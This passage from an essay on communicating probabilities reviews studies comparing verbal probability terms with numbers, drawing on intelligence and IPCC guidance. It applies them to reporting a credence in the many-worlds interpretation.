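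A required vocabulary can also keep awkward claims out of a report. *Uncertainty* describes how the IPCC's fourth assessment left out the possible rapid flow of the polar ice sheets and only noted the omission, even though such flow could greatly affect sea levels. Later guidance encouraged authors to cover unlikely outcomes with serious consequences.

Two amendments to Directive 203 since 2015 concern annual training for analysts and the official who hears complaints about bias. Neither changed the seven bands, which appear to be the same in 2026. The directive is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The IPCC used its 2010 guidance for both its fifth and sixth assessments. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear. The IPCC agreed on the outlines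 of its seventh assessment in February 2025 and could still adopt new guidance for it.

### What readers take the words to mean

An official definition helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight statements from US intelligence reports to 924 people, just over half of them Australian. One was that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's authors meant.

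The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term. Another could click a link to the full table, and a third could point at the term to make the range pop up. The last group saw only the words.

Wintle and colleagues measured understanding by comparing each participant's range with the official one. For example, a participant might think "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent.

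| What participants saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them ever used them. Printing the range in brackets beside the word helped much more, but 18 percent of best estimates still fell outside it. Participants also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for hard-to-test hypotheses, since authors who favor one interpretation of quantum mechanics will often want to call the others unlikely.

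People seem to misunderstand the IPCC's terms even more. Wintle and colleagues cite a study by David Budescu and others in which people read sentences from IPCC reports. Their average best estimate was 44 percent for "unlikely" and 54 percent for "likely". The official ranges are below 33 percent and above 66 percent, and two-thirds of the participants had access to them.

In another experiment, a numerical range worked just as well alone as with a verbal label. The 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. They first looked at NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent and "likely" means 60 to 90 percent. They then read a forecast that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, with the probability given as a word, a range, or both. Among people who saw only the word, the median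 estimate was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely".

The result for the words is probably less bad than it looks, because some people say "50 percent" when they mean "I don't know". About 11 percent of the people who saw only the word answered roughly 50 percent with no range around it, compared with 0.3 percent of those who saw numbers. Those 11 percent may not have been translating the word into a probability. Without the answers near 50, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges.

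*CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) presents a larger dataset, with answers from over 5,000 people who took an online quiz. Participants compared pairs of phrases, such as "likely" and "probable", and said which meant a higher probability. They then gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100 percent. One of the ten pairs appeared twice to check whether people answered consistently. Kucharski found that people differed greatly in how they interpreted some phrases, such as "might happen", and that they strongly favored round numbers. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the general public. The dataset is open, so anyone who plans to use one of the 19 phrases can look up how readers are likely to interpret it.

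### Calculating with words

Vague words become vaguer when people combine them. Suppose an argument for many-worlds needs three independent premises, and its author calls each one "likely". On the US scale, each premise has a probability between 0.55 and 0.80, so the probability that all three are true lies between

0.55³ ≈ 0.17 and 0.80³ ≈ 0.51

If an argument has three premises labelled "likely", the result could be "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "roughly even", and readers can't tell which. Many would probably think the conclusion is likely, which is false over the whole range. If the premises had numbers, readers could multiply them.

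In four experiments, David Mandel and colleagues asked people to average and multiply probabilities, giving some people words and others numbers. People with better numerical skills outperformed others when given numbers, but not when given words. Participants also translated the same word into numbers inconsistently within a short time. So it seems that even readers who know how to multiply probabilities may not do so when an author gives them only words.

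### Credibility and implied advice

Authors might also worry that one format makes them look less trustworthy. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this on 258 people, then repeated the experiment with 601 others. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it a chance of about 20 or 70 percent (25 or 75 percent in the second experiment). They imagined acting on the forecast, learned what happened to the stock, and rated the adviser.

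When the adviser had given a rise in the stock a low probability, participants found the adviser more credible for having used a number if the stock rose anyway, and for having said "unlikely" if it fell. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

Collins and Mandel explain this by the outcome each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" makes people think about the stock not rising, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20 percent chance" makes them think about a possible rise, so the advice is less clear. Clear advice earns more credit if it turns out well and more blame if it doesn't. In the second experiment, participants did say "unlikely" gave a clearer recommendation than "about a 25 percent chance".

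Collins and Mandel cite earlier experiments by Sarah Jenkins and others, who found no significant difference in credibility between words and numbers before participants knew the outcome. Since Alice's readers will never learn whether many-worlds is true, her choice of format may have little effect on how much they trust her, but it could affect what they do with her opinion. "Many-worlds is unlikely" sounds like advice to ignore it, while "many-worlds has about one chance in three" could sound like a reason to study it.

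### Whether numbers create false precision

Bostrom avoids giving a number for the simulation hypothesis partly because readers might think it more precise than it is. Many national security officials have the same worry about intelligence reports. In *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

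In one experiment, participants considered proposals such as a hostage rescue in Syria or a drone strike in Yemen. Some read the chances in words and others as equivalent percentages, such as 65 percent for "likely". If numbers made the estimates seem more rigorous than they were, people who saw them should have been more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information.

Participants given numbers were instead more cautious. On a seven-point scale, average support for acting was 0.4 points lower with numbers among the online participants, and 0.8 points lower among 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue. Among the other 208 officials it was 0.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for waiting was between 0.3 and 1.0 points higher with numbers in all three groups. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information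 is sometimes the best decision, but their results are evidence against the idea that numbers give readers false confidence.

In the other experiment, which concerned writers, officials and online participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. To score both kinds of answer in the same way, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven bands that matched the terms and gave every answer in a band the same value. Brier scores were worse for people who used percentages, by 13 percent among officials and 11 percent among online participants.

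The main reason seems to be overconfidence. People who used percentages gave more extreme answers. They chose a probability in the lowest band more than three times as often as people who used words chose "remote". The size of the gap depends on how one translates the words into numbers, and two other translations reduced it to between 4 and 9 percent. Most of the gap came from the weakest participants, and the format made no significant difference among those who scored better than the median.

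Friedman and colleagues expect training to correct this overconfidence, because experienced forecasters in other studies did not show it. The experiment suggests that people without such training go wrong when they use extreme numbers. An author who feels sure that we are not Boltzmann brains should therefore probably be more wary of writing "0.01 percent" for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis than of writing "33 percent" for many-worlds.

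### Why people choose words

People seem to prefer words to numbers when they are uncertain because they lack knowledge. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, asked people how certain they were about obscure facts, such as whether Reynes is a small village in France, and about games of chance, such as rolling an even number with a die. People could answer however they liked. When 55 people answered aloud, they used only words for 83 percent of the obscure facts but for 36 percent of the games. When 201 others answered in writing, the figures were 70 and 30 percent.

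One explanation is that people can work out an exact probability for a die roll but not for a fact about a French village. To test this, Juanchich and Sirota ran a third experiment, with 220 people, in which a pie chart showed an exact probability for every question. The difference almost disappeared: 42 percent of answers were in words for the obscure facts and 41 percent for the games. So people may avoid numbers mainly because they have no exact number in mind, rather than because words express ignorance better.

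Many-worlds is more like the French village than the die, and nobody can supply a pie chart of its probability. We should therefore expect most people to describe that probability in words, but their choice is little evidence of which format would serve their readers better. According to Teigen, listeners generally prefer to receive numbers, though less strongly when the probability is only vaguely known.

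The phrasing around a number matters too. Teigen describes research by Gülden Ülkümen and others, who found that people tend to use words like "chance" and "likely" for random events and words like "sure" and "confident" for their own knowledge. "There is a 33 percent chance that many-worlds is true" could therefore suggest that a random process decides the matter, while "I am about 33 percent confident in many-worlds" makes it clearer that the number is a credence. The phrasing can also change the number people give. In one study, people predicting the winner of a race gave higher figures when they began with "I am ... certain" than with "It is ... certain."

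### Applying these results to claims that never resolve

Nearly all of this research concerns questions whose answers people can find out. The results about understanding should still apply to many-worlds, because participants judged what an author meant, not whether the author was right. For example, if Alice calls many-worlds "unlikely" and a reader takes that to mean 50 percent, the reader has misunderstood her whether or not many-worlds is true.

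It is less certain that the results about overconfidence apply to hard-to-test hypotheses, because Friedman and colleagues could score only answers to questions that had been settled. Five of their 40 questions had no verifiable answer at the time, such as whether senior Pakistani intelligence officers had known where Osama bin Laden was hiding. The researchers found no sign that the differences between words and numbers depended on the type of question. But unlike many-worlds, the bin Laden question is about ordinary human affairs, and somebody knows the answer.

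People who read numbers wanted more information before they approved a dangerous operation, and this extra caution is the hardest result to apply to many-worlds. Readers considering many-worlds usually have no operation to approve, and much of the information that would help them consists of arguments. A number might prompt them to look for those arguments, but nobody appears to have tested this.

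### What labels leave out

Standard labels fail most clearly for very small probabilities. The lowest US band goes down only to 1 percent, so the directive has no term for one in a million. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers one in a million, but also anything just under 1 percent. Friedman and colleagues complain that the US terms don't even distinguish 1 in 20 from 1 in 100.

The difference matters as soon as evidence arrives. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a credence of 1 percent and another gives it one in a million, and both then receive evidence that favors it by a Bayes factor of 1,000:

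1 percent: odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, a credence of about 0.91

one in a million: odds of about 1 to 1,000,000 become 1 to 1,000, a credence of about 0.001

One of them should now mostly believe the hypothesis, while the other should still reject it. If both had begun by calling it "exceptionally unlikely", nobody could have predicted that they would disagree. Whole percentages are little better, because one in a million rounds to zero. An author needs to write "one in a million" or give the odds.

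A verbal label can be reasonable here, because few people can justify choosing one in a million over one in a hundred thousand, and a good forecasting record is only weak evidence that someone can judge such small probabilities. "Below 1 percent, but I can't say how far below" may be the most accurate report of some people's opinion about Boltzmann brains. That is still more informative than "remote". When Wintle and colleagues asked people what "almost no chance" meant, the answers were higher than the official 1 to 5 percent, which suggests that many readers would overestimate "remote" too.

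Labels also work badly when there are more than two possibilities. Teigen points out that official scales treat an "even chance" as 50 percent, although people who each hold one ticket in a raffle also have an even chance of winning, which may be tiny. Alice's earlier credences were 0.4 in many-worlds, 0.3 in Bohmian mechanics and 0.3 in collapse theories. On the US scale all three are "unlikely", so a reader couldn't tell from the labels that she considered many-worlds the most likely.

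### A report on many-worlds in four forms

Alice now has a credence of 1/3 in many-worlds. Here are four ways she could report it:

- As a label: "Many-worlds is unlikely to be true."
- As a percentage: "My credence in many-worlds is 33 percent."
- As a range: "My credence in many-worlds is between 13 and 53 percent."
- As a number with its basis: "My credence in many-worlds is about 1/3. This is a judgment about arguments, not a calculation from data. I think Adlam and Barandes have an even chance of being right that many-worlds can't account for the Born rule. I would go to about 2/3 if they were wrong and almost to 0 if they were right. Ordinary measurements won't change its odds against Bohmian mechanics. If experiments ruled out every collapse theory, to which I give 20 percent, I would go to about 42 percent, and if they confirmed a collapse, almost to 0."

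Suppose Ben, who gives many-worlds a credence of 0.1, reads each version. He learns from the label that Alice probably leans against many-worlds, but not by how much. The CIA's respondents most often took "unlikely" to mean 20 percent, while the participants in Collins and Mandel's second experiment took it to mean 48 percent on average. Ben may well think he and Alice agree. He also wouldn't notice if she later moved from 33 to 42 percent, since both are "unlikely" on the US scale.

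Ben can tell from the percentage that Alice finds many-worlds more than three times as probable as he does, and he can use the number in a calculation. But he can't tell how she arrived at it or whether she would give it up tomorrow. She could have got 33 percent by dividing her credence equally among three interpretations, without considering any argument.

The range clearly shows that something is unsettled, but not what. Ben might also pay attention only to the end he likes. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people tend to interpret ranges in ways that fit their existing views, and that adding a best estimate reduces this tendency. Teigen adds that people often see precise estimates as a sign of expertise, so a range as wide as Alice's could make her seem less knowledgeable than someone who wrote "33 percent" with no more evidence.

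Only the longest of the four versions helps Ben find out why he and Alice disagree, so that they can discuss it. Suppose he also thinks that Adlam and Barandes have an even chance of being right, and would give many-worlds almost no credence if they were. His credence of 0.1 then implies that he would give it only 0.2 if they were wrong, compared with Alice's 2/3. The Born rule therefore can't be the source of their disagreement. Perhaps Ben objects to unobservable worlds, or is more confident than Alice that physicists will extend Bohmian mechanics to the rest of physics.

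This version also has drawbacks. It takes about a hundred words instead of seven, and it contains several numbers that are as much a matter of judgment as the 1/3. Someone who quotes Alice will probably keep the 1/3 and drop the rest, much as only "50–50" made it into the headline about Kipping's work. Moving the explanation to an appendix would make this worse, since fewer than half of the people in Wintle and colleagues' experiment opened a table that was one click away. If Alice has room for only one sentence, she could write, "About 1 in 3, mostly depending on whether many-worlds can account for the Born rule."
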